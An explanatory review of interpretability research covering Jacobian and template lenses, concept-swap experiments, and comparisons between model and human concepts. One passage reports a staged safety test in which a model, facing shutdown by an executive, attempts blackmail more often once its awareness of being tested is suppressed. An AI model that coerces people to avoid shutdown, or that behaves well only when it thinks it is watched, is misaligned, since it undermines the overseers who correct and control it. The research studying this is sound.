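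The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead measures what a vector tends to make the model say. Suppose a researcher changes one number in a middle-layer vector very slightly. Every number in the final vectors will then change a little, at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change. Gurnee and colleagues computed it for 1,000 samples of text, 128 tokens each, and averaged over the samples, over every position $t$ and over every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

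$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before its last step. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, the formula would give the logit lens. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the *J-lens vector* for one token, the direction in which a small change raises that token's score the most, on average, now or later.

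Averaging the Jacobian over contexts separates a general disposition to say a word from the use of a concept in one context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pushing along some direction raises the score of "ant" by 0.2 in each of ten contexts. In one of them, a question about how many legs the animal has, the push also raises "6" by 0.9. The Jacobian from that context alone would suggest that the direction means "6". On average over all ten, the push raises "ant" by 0.2 and "6" by 0.09. The average can also hide an effect that matters in only a few contexts. Like any derivative, it describes small pushes and may not predict the effect of large ones.

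Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of task where they knew which intermediate concept the model had to work out before answering. The J-lens found this concept most reliably in all six, though its lead over the logit lens was small in two. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, but this isn't a defect because it is meant to find what comes before the answer.

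Some positions in the text contribute very noisy Jacobians to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines them using learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It also filters out spurious tokens. In their preliminary tests, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than the original.

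### Words from neither the prompt nor the answer

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". In the middle layers, the J-lens gives "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in the larger Claude Opus 4.5, the J-lens gives 21, then 42, and finally the answer, 49.

The words can also be unrelated to the text the model is writing. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall", the top token partway through "crookedly" was "orange" over a range of layers. The readout switched to "edly", the token the model had to write next, only in the last few layers.

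Other readouts look like assessments. In one prompt, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. At the word "is", the lens gives "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a dose of 1,000 mg, it gives "safely" and "safe". Before the model is trained as an assistant, its readout is about pain at both doses.

A token can therefore label something more abstract than its own occurrence in the text. The label can also be in a different language from the conversation. When Sonnet 4.5 is asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", it answers in Chinese, but the middle-layer readout includes the English words "big" and "bigger".

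### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than a residual-stream vector has dimensions, so a weighted sum of J-lens vectors can reproduce any activation if the weights can be positive or negative. Saying that an activation is made of words would then be uninformative, so Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as the set of vectors that can be built from only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights.

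The limit on how many vectors a sum can use determines which points it can reach. For example, with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, sums that use only one direction cover just three rays, while sums that use up to two cover the whole plane. The limit of 25 is somewhat arbitrary, but in layers from about 38 to 92, it matches the number of J-lens vectors that typically improve the fit more than random directions would.

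Any activation is the sum of its nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explain.

### Swapping one word for another

A word that appears in a readout might play no part in producing the answer. To test this, the researchers exchange two J-lens vectors, say those for "spider" and "ant". They put the two vectors in a matrix $V$, measure how much of each the activation contains, and swap the amounts:

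$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c).$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ extracts the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. If $h$ contains 3 units of "spider" and none of "ant", $h'$ contains none of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The part of $h$ perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

After this swap, Sonnet 4.5 answers "6" to the question about legs. Across 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept for a random one from the same category changed the answer to match the new concept in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping intermediate concepts took effect in earlier layers than swapping answers, so the model seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer. This makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the "spider" vector contained some of the answer "8".

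Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes another example, in which the same swap of "France" for "China" changed the answers to four questions, about the capital, language, continent and currency. This is evidence that different computations read the country along the same direction. The summary argues that the swap would have changed at most one answer if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question. That doesn't follow, because the researchers made the swap at every position and across a band of layers, which could alter many copies at once.

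The example also worked better than average. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and doubling its strength raised this to 101 (53%). It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Failures were most common where the original word had been only weakly present, so the model may have represented those concepts differently.

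A stronger test uses a representation of the concept found without the lens. The researchers averaged activations from prompts that involve the concept, subtracted the average for other concepts, and split the result into its J-space part and the remainder. They then used each part separately to swap one concept for another. The first column below covers prompts where the model silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then had to name it. A swap succeeded if the replacement was among the top five outputs. The second column covers 90 two-step questions, where a swap succeeded only if the answer for the replacement ranked first.

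| What the researchers swapped | Naming the chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance of the concepts in the first test and roughly 10–15% in the second. The result in the first column is less surprising than it looks, since J-lens vectors are by definition the directions that make the model output particular words. The second column is better evidence because the swapped concept is not the answer. The remainder had little effect in either test, and most of that effect depended on later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

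### What the model can do without the J-space

The same information can affect one task through the J-space and another outside it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and, while the model read a question about each, swapped the name of the passage's language for another in the J-space. With "Spanish" replaced by "French", the model identified a Spanish passage as French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

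The split was even clearer for character counts. Earlier work on Haiku 3.5 found that the model decides where to break a line using a count represented on a curve. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with a fixed line width, no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it had to give only the first letter of the count, the swap changed "F" to "S". A model can thus use one representation of a quantity for routine tasks and another, closer to the words for it, to answer questions.

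To test the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens to avoid blocking the model's answer directly. Even with the widest band, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice exam questions, judging sentiment and grammar, finding the odd one out and extracting answers from a passage. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. Performance on open trivia questions, analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

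Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. However, the tasks the model could still do mostly involve choosing among given options or copying from a text, while most of the tasks it did worse on involve producing words of its own. The researchers exempted the likely next tokens from suppression, but not words the model would need a little later, so suppressing upcoming words could explain part of the decline. It can't explain all of it, because under suppression the model solved school maths problems much better when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, even though writing out the reasoning takes far more words.

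### One vector for each token

Each J-lens vector belongs to one entry in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer determines which concepts can have a label. "Blackmail" takes more than one token, so the lens can show only "black". "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot", and "prompt injection" appears as two words that a reader has to put together. The financial and river meanings of "bank" share a single vector, averaged over texts about both.

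Some concepts are spread over many tokens. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model usually recognises that the scenario is staged, but no single token means "this is a test". The researchers chose 28 tokens, including "fake", "scenario" and fragments such as "hypoth" and "evalu", and removed the directions for all of them. The model then said it was being tested in 3% of responses, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 to 13. The directions clearly affect the model's behaviour, but a person had to judge which ones to group into a concept.

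A readout also lists tokens without showing how they are related, as with "spider", "legs" and "eight". At some positions, the researchers can't make sense of the top tokens. In the first third of the layers, nearly all readouts are noise, and it is unclear whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens can't read what they contain.

Most of the activation lies outside the J-space. Only a small fraction of sparse-autoencoder features point along J-space directions, and the others mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping. But the part outside the J-space also carried most of the variance in the concept representations used for the swaps, and the model still continued a Spanish passage in Spanish when the J-space contained "French".

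### Labels for longer words and phrases

A derivative doesn't extend easily to longer words, because the probability of the second token depends on the model having already produced the first. Gurnee and colleagues get around this with a *template lens*. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that end just before the word would naturally appear, without using it earlier. They averaged the activations at the end of these passages to get $\mu_w$, subtracted the average $\mu$ for the other words, and corrected for the way activations vary together:

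$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records that variation, and the small term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable. The result is a direction that separates contexts where the model is about to output the word from contexts where it isn't, however many tokens the word has.

The researchers tested both lenses on 126 two-step questions whose hidden concept took one to four tokens. The J-lens did well on single tokens and much worse as the concept got longer. The template lens did about equally well at every length, though slightly worse than the J-lens on single tokens. Swaps showed a similar pattern. Replacing the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, but swapping the first tokens of the two names did not. Some concepts that the J-lens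 misses therefore have a single direction for the whole word, as one would expect if models rebuild words from their pieces.

Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes gives the final answer too early and misses the steps before it. Some words rank highly on unrelated text, and the researchers had to filter them out by hand. In the last layer, the word the model went on to write was among the top ten only 67% of the time. Each word requires a few hundred runs of the model, and someone has to choose the list of words in advance.

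There are too many possible phrases to choose a list in advance. The *oracle lens* uses one model trained to convert any phrase into a template vector and another trained to propose phrases whose vectors add up to the activation. In Haiku 4.5, it accounted for an average of 31% of the variance, after the same correction for how activations vary together. In the blackmail scenario, where the J-lens could show only "black", the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing". For a piece of faulty code, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug. At most positions, though, its phrases read like predictions of the coming text. Phrases that described the situation appeared mainly at full stops, line breaks and similar boundaries, where other studies have also found that models gather information about the preceding text.

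In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) drop the link to vocabulary directions altogether. One language model describes an activation in ordinary prose, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. They train the two models together, rewarding accurate reconstruction. Such descriptions can state relations that a list of tokens can't. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that because the two models adapt to each other, the first could learn to add details that help the second without being true of the activation. The oracle lens reduces this risk by fixing the phrase-to-vector step before training the model that proposes phrases.

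### How many ideas a readout contains

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, whom Anthropic invited to comment on the work, question the figure of about 25 active concepts. They suspect that describing activations with output tokens inflates the count, since several tokens may describe aspects of one thing.

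In an experiment with word lists, Sonnet 4.5's readout already contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean" after the model had read only "shark". When a list had 80 words from one category, nearly all of them appeared in the readout within the first few items, including words the model hadn't reached yet. When the words were unrelated, the readout contained only about six of the words read so far at any point, and one or two in any single layer. A long list of animals in a readout is therefore better understood as one idea, "animals", expressed as many tokens.

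The commentary also stresses that the J-space shares its neurons with everything else the model represents, so nobody can isolate it by listing neurons. The model's weights do act differently on its directions, however. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but it amplifies the output vectors of single neurons hardly more than random ones. Neel Nanda, who wrote a separate commentary, independently replicated some of the paper's findings on an open-weight model.

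Dehaene and Naccache had also asked whether concepts enter the J-space gradually or all at once. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by blending the input embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", in proportions ranging from all one to all the other. In the early layers, the vector at the blended position moved between the two countries roughly in step with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country, then switched abruptly to the other as the blend changed. This measurement doesn't use the lens, so it is independent evidence that the middle layers settle on one discrete concept, at least when the choice is between two countries with single-token names.

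### Partial descriptions as a research goal

A lens describes some of what a model is computing without accounting for every neuron or weight behind it. Anthropic's interpretability team now gives partial accounts like this more priority. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had long been to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. As of December 2026, the team puts more effort into work that could help AI safety immediately or within about 18 months, and into describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

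## How model concepts compare with human ones

Even if a lens labels an activation "bird", the model may not group the same animals together as people do, or treat a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin. Nobody can inspect a person's concept of a bird, and it isn't obvious which numbers in a model make up the concept. Researchers therefore mostly compare human and model concepts indirectly, by checking whether concepts that are similar to each other for people are also similar in the model.

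### Three animals

Researchers can compare a model's concepts with human ones by asking people to rate how similar pairs of things are, computing how similar the model's vectors are for the same pairs, and correlating the two sets of scores. Suppose people rate three pairs of animals from 0 to 10, and two invented models represent each animal with two numbers. In model A, "dog" is (4, 3), "wolf" is (3, 4) and "goldfish" is (5, 0). In model B, "dog" is still (4, 3), but "wolf" is (5, 0) and "goldfish" is (3, 4).

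| Pair | People's rating | Cosine similarity, model A | Cosine similarity, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, wolf | 9 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Dog, goldfish | 3 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Wolf, goldfish | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs and $d$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Model A orders the pairs as people do, so $\rho$ is 1. Model B swaps the top two, so $\rho$ is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5. With only three pairs, a random order would match people's one time in six, so real studies use hundreds of pairs.

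If three concept vectors all undergo the same rotation, the numbers in them change but the similarities between them stay the same. A researcher can therefore compare similarities without knowing what any single number stands for. But even a perfect correlation between two systems' similarities shows only that they arrange their concepts alike, not why. A model might place "dog" near "goldfish" because both are pets, or because both words often occur near "bowl".

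People disagree with one another, but most studies compare models with an average across people. *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025) compared models with brain responses recorded while people worked on abstract patterns. The models matched the group average better than they matched individual participants. Averaging removes noise, but also real differences between people.

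### Counting shared neurons

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, measured similarity by counting the neurons that two concepts share. For each concept, such as "cat", they had a language model write 400 sentences about it, and they took 1,000 sentences about other concepts for contrast. They then treated each neuron as a cat detector, ranking the sentences by how strongly they activated it. A neuron that put all the cat sentences first would score 1, and one that ranked them at random would score about 0.29. Neurons that scored above 0.5 counted as "experts" on cats. The similarity of two concepts $a$ and $b$ is the overlap between their sets of experts:

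$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{|E(a) \cap E(b)|}{|E(a) \cup E(b)|}.$$

If "cat" and "dog" had 300 experts each and shared 200 of them, their similarity would be 200/400, or 0.5.

The researchers compared these overlaps with people's ratings of 1,000 word pairs. The correlation was 0.70 for the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, 0.77 for the 1-billion version and 0.79 for the 12-billion version. The largest model came close to the agreement between people, which was 0.84. A revised version of the paper, *ExpertLens* (2026), describes the match as equal to that between people and better than the match from sparse-autoencoder features.

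The expert neurons also reflected how people nest categories. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 42% of the neurons that were experts on all four of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts on "animal". For four sports and "sport", the figure was 76%. The overlap was below 10% between the broad words and unrelated words, and below 15% between the broad words and the members of a different category.

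Some of the agreement may come from words that the sentences for different concepts share. As the researchers point out, texts about cats often mention dogs. Neurons that respond to words like "fur" and "pet" could therefore be experts on both. The texts alone can't produce the result, because the correlation wasn't significant at the start of training. But a model that had learned little more than which words go together might still produce a high correlation. Counting the words that two sets of sentences share would show how much of the 0.79 correlation this explains.

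Fedzechkina and colleagues also didn't change any neurons, so their result shows what information is available but not whether the model uses it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tests causation in a different task, in which people and models picked the more likely outcome of everyday situations. The researchers disturbed groups of neurons and measured how far the models' answers moved away from people's. Neurons that encoded the specific content of a situation contributed disproportionately to the match between the models' answers and people's, even though the models also represented the situation's abstract structure.

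### Robins and penguins

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They tested more than 40 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, against data from classic 1970s psychology experiments in which people rated how good an example each item was of its category. A robin, for instance, is a much more typical bird than a penguin. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

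The researchers first tested whether models form the same broad categories as humans. They used the k-means algorithm to group items with similar vectors, then compared these groups with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for the input embeddings and 0.55 for each model's best layer. However, a table in the same paper lists input-embedding scores that never exceed 0.3 and are close to zero for several large models. This discrepancy makes the broad match less certain.

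Next, they tested typicality by computing how close each item's vector was to the vector for the category name, as with "robin" and "bird". The correlations with human ratings were below 0.2 for most models, and usually even lower in the layer that had sorted the items best. BERT, an older and much smaller model, reached 0.38 on one of the three datasets. Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored between 0.35 and 0.44.

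Shani and colleagues explain these results by arguing that language models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. They score a way of grouping items by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \in c}\lVert e_i - \bar{e}_c\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the number of bits you learn about an item's identity from knowing its group. With eight items in two groups of four, it is one bit, because knowing the group halves the possibilities. The second term is the average squared distance between an item's vector $e_i$ and the centre of its group, $\bar{e}_c$. Groups found by k-means were always more efficient than human categories, with lower scores.

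The scoring method nearly guarantees the result of this comparison. Human categories have no vectors of their own, so the score's second term has to use a model's vectors for them too. K-means forms its clusters by making that term small, which people never had the chance to do. The score also had no significant relationship with how well 13 models did on a standard set of exam questions.

### Models or measures

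Most of the disagreement between the two studies seems to come from their measures. When Fedzechkina and colleagues compared word vectors from Pythia's last layer, the correlation with human ratings never exceeded 0.25, whereas shared neurons gave 0.79 with the same models and ratings. The result for vectors is much closer to what Shani and colleagues found. However, the comparison between vectors and neurons was uneven, because each set of expert neurons was identified from hundreds of sentences, while each vector came from a single word in a layer that mainly prepares the next prediction.

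Word2Vec's success supports the same conclusion. A method from 2013 probably doesn't capture the concept of a bird better than a 70-billion-parameter Llama does. But each Word2Vec vector has to hold everything the method has learned about a word, while a modern model can compute much of that information in its layers. Modern tokenizers also split many items into pieces, whose vectors Shani and colleagues averaged. Such an average poorly represents a word that the model would normally assemble in its early layers. Splitting can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma's tokenizer splits the items as rarely as BERT's and Gemma still scores lower.

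The category name may also be a bad reference point. In Pythia, "dog" and "cat" shared more experts with each other than either shared with "animal". If category names generally behave differently from the names of their members, closeness to "bird" could be a weak measure of typicality even in a model that represents typicality well. The paper also contradicts itself about which reference point it used, because its results captions describe closeness to the centre of the category rather than to its name.

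The comparison also depends on how much each direction counts. Cosine similarity is most sensitive to the directions in which vectors differ most. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, found that these are not the directions that best predict brain activity in people listening to speech. A small set of directions was enough to predict that activity, but the researchers needed many more when they chose directions by how much the model's vectors vary along them. A model can therefore match people in ways that barely affect an overall similarity score.

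The studies' tests also differ in difficulty. A model that represented only which words belong to the same category could do fairly well on a mixture of related and unrelated pairs. It could not predict typicality, because it would not distinguish robins from penguins, which are both birds. Fedzechkina and colleagues suspect that their own task was too easy, since even their smallest model did well and the relationships began to appear about 3% of the way through training. Applying the shared-neuron measure to the typicality ratings would show whether models lack this finer structure. Until then, the low correlations are weak evidence that they lack it.

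### When prediction should recover the concepts

The informal argument for expecting human-like concepts in a model is that they help it to predict text. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, turn this into a theorem. They assume that hidden concepts $c$, each with a limited number of possible values, generate both the text so far, $x$, and the next token, $y$:

$$p(x,y) = \sum_c p(x \mid c)\,p(y \mid c)\,p(c).$$

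A perfectly trained model gives every next token its true probability. Under further conditions, its final vector is then approximately

$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b.$$

The brackets contain the logarithm of the probability of each possible combination of concept values, given the text. The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ are the same for all texts.

If the only concept is whether a text is French or English, the vector moves along a single direction as the evidence changes, in proportion to the log-odds of French. These log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. A linear probe can detect the language by reading them. Adding a fixed vector multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so a vector that raises a probability of 50% to 90% would raise one of 90% to about 99%. The theorem offers one explanation for why probes, steering vectors and differences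 such as "man" minus "woman" tend to work.

The assumptions limit what the proof shows about human concepts. In the first formula, the preceding words affect the next token only through the concepts. But "or" is likely after "po" because of how "poor" is spelled. To fit real text, the hidden variables would have to include half-finished words as well as ideas such as "French". The proof doesn't require any of these variables to be recognisable to a person. The paper calls them human-interpretable, but that is an assumption about where text comes from, not a result about models.

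The text and its next token must also determine the concepts with near certainty, which excludes much ambiguous writing. The theorem also requires many tokens that each barely change the probabilities of the concepts, which keeps the approximation error small. However, $A$ is built from those same small changes, so this condition also shrinks the signal, and the theorem doesn't compare the error with the signal.

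Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, but a vector in Llama 3.1 8B has only 4,096 numbers. A matrix that maps a million numbers to 4,096 can't be invertible, so different states of the concepts could produce the same vector. The conference abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am* calls the transformation invertible, while the full paper claims only that it is linear.

Liu and colleagues tested consequences of the theorem in experiments with 27 two-valued concepts. For each concept, they took pairs of words that differ in it, computed the difference between the vectors in each pair, and trained a linear classifier. As predicted, each classifier aligned much more closely with the difference for its own concept than with those for the others. This is a mild test because the differences and the classifiers came from the same word vectors. The researchers also searched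 four kinds of sparse autoencoder for the feature that best matched each concept, and the average correlations were below 0.8. Even if a model's last layer encodes such concepts linearly, a method that looks for them without labels may not separate them cleanly.

### The argument for new words

Some of what a model represents may have no human counterpart, and so no name. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen, and they propose inventing words for both kinds. One reason is that a familiar label, such as "sentiment neuron", invites confirmation bias.

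They also think that words come to have a useful level of detail. A complete record of a model's computation is exact but explains little, just as a full wiring diagram of a roundworm's nervous system hasn't explained how the worm behaves. A remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too vague to predict much. Words that stay in use tend to fall between these extremes, and people can combine them, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

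An obvious objection to *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* is that existing words can already describe new things, at greater length. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this and answer that long descriptions are clumsy to use and hard to combine. That is a good reason to want new words, but it doesn't show that we can't understand AI without them.

### Training a model on a new word

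Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the idea on Google's Gemma 3 4B in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They added one new word to the model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word. Each training question was followed by "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, and each training answer showed the intended quality, such as flattery.

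The team then asked Gemma what the new word meant. A model's account of itself might be invented, so they replaced the word with Gemma's description or a synonym it had suggested, and checked whether the answers changed in the same way. The table shows how much each version closed the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples.

| Intended quality | New word | Gemma's description | Best synonym |
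|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The descriptions often work nearly as well as the word itself, although the training included no descriptions. But they can be misleading. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as meaning incomplete or incoherent answers, "like a digital shrug". A person would distinguish an incoherent answer from a confident, false one, but both could count as wrong, so the substitution test might not show the difference.

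Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for an early version of the word for one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, and *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) likewise says that such words make little sense to people. That seems overstated for "lack", since a person asked for a "lack answer" might well guess that it should leave things out. Gemma and Gemini also come from the same company, so the word may not have the same effect on other models.

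### Whether people can learn the word

All seven qualities in the table are human concepts that the researchers taught to the model. Teaching people a model's concepts is harder, because a word for a machine concept is useful only if people can learn what it covers. Hewitt and colleagues accept this condition and borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that a learner can master things just beyond what they can do alone. The chess players who learned AlphaZero's concepts fit this idea, but each had won a world championship title, and most people who want to understand a language model have no comparable expertise.

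The position paper included one attempt to capture a machine concept. The researchers had a Gemma model rate its own answers out of five, then trained a new word on the contrast between the best-rated and worst-rated ones. Answers averaged 3.8 when the prompt asked for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not" good ones. Refusals were often among the lowest-rated answers, a modest finding about the model's preferences that the researchers could state in ordinary English. The later paper describes a word trained to mean answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. That word is a better candidate for a concept without a human name.

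Both papers measure whether a model responds to the word. To test whether people can learn from it too, researchers could show them answers written with and without the word, then ask them to sort new ones. If people succeeded but couldn't explain how, they would have learned something from the word that they hadn't learned from their existing vocabulary. If they failed, the word would be a way to control the model's behaviour, like a steering vector, and would explain that behaviour no better than a steering vector does.

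### Understanding in an unfamiliar form

The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that models have a form of understanding, though one radically unlike ours. Their main example of a concept is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that brings together many appearances of the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in different languages, and its strongest responses were only to that bridge. The feature also affects what the model writes. When researchers amplified it, the model answered a question about the most calorific food at McDonald's by naming the bridge.

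Beckmann and Queloz describe a third level of understanding, above concepts and facts, in which a model grasps a principle that connects many facts. Their evidence includes "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly begins to solve new ones. Its internal complexity falls at the same time, as though it had replaced a list of answers with a rule. The rule may not be one that people use. For example, one network learned to do clock arithmetic using Fourier transforms.

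Some writers stress that a model learns a distinction only if it helps to predict text. People have other reasons to draw distinctions and other ways to learn them, such as seeing a bird fly. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) defends the view that models abstract through meaning, but acknowledges that a model has direct access only to the traces that such events leave in language. A model's concept and a human concept with the same name could therefore agree across most written uses and differ elsewhere.

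Beckmann and Queloz think machine understanding is so foreign because models rely on parallel mechanisms, with several processes working on one task at once. The partial signals that add up to "German" in the Merkel example fit this description. But parallel processing alone doesn't separate models from people, since human reading also seems to have more than one route, as the comparison with deep dyslexia suggested. A stronger case would have to show that models combine many more mechanisms than people do, or that their mechanisms contradict one another in ways that people's do not.
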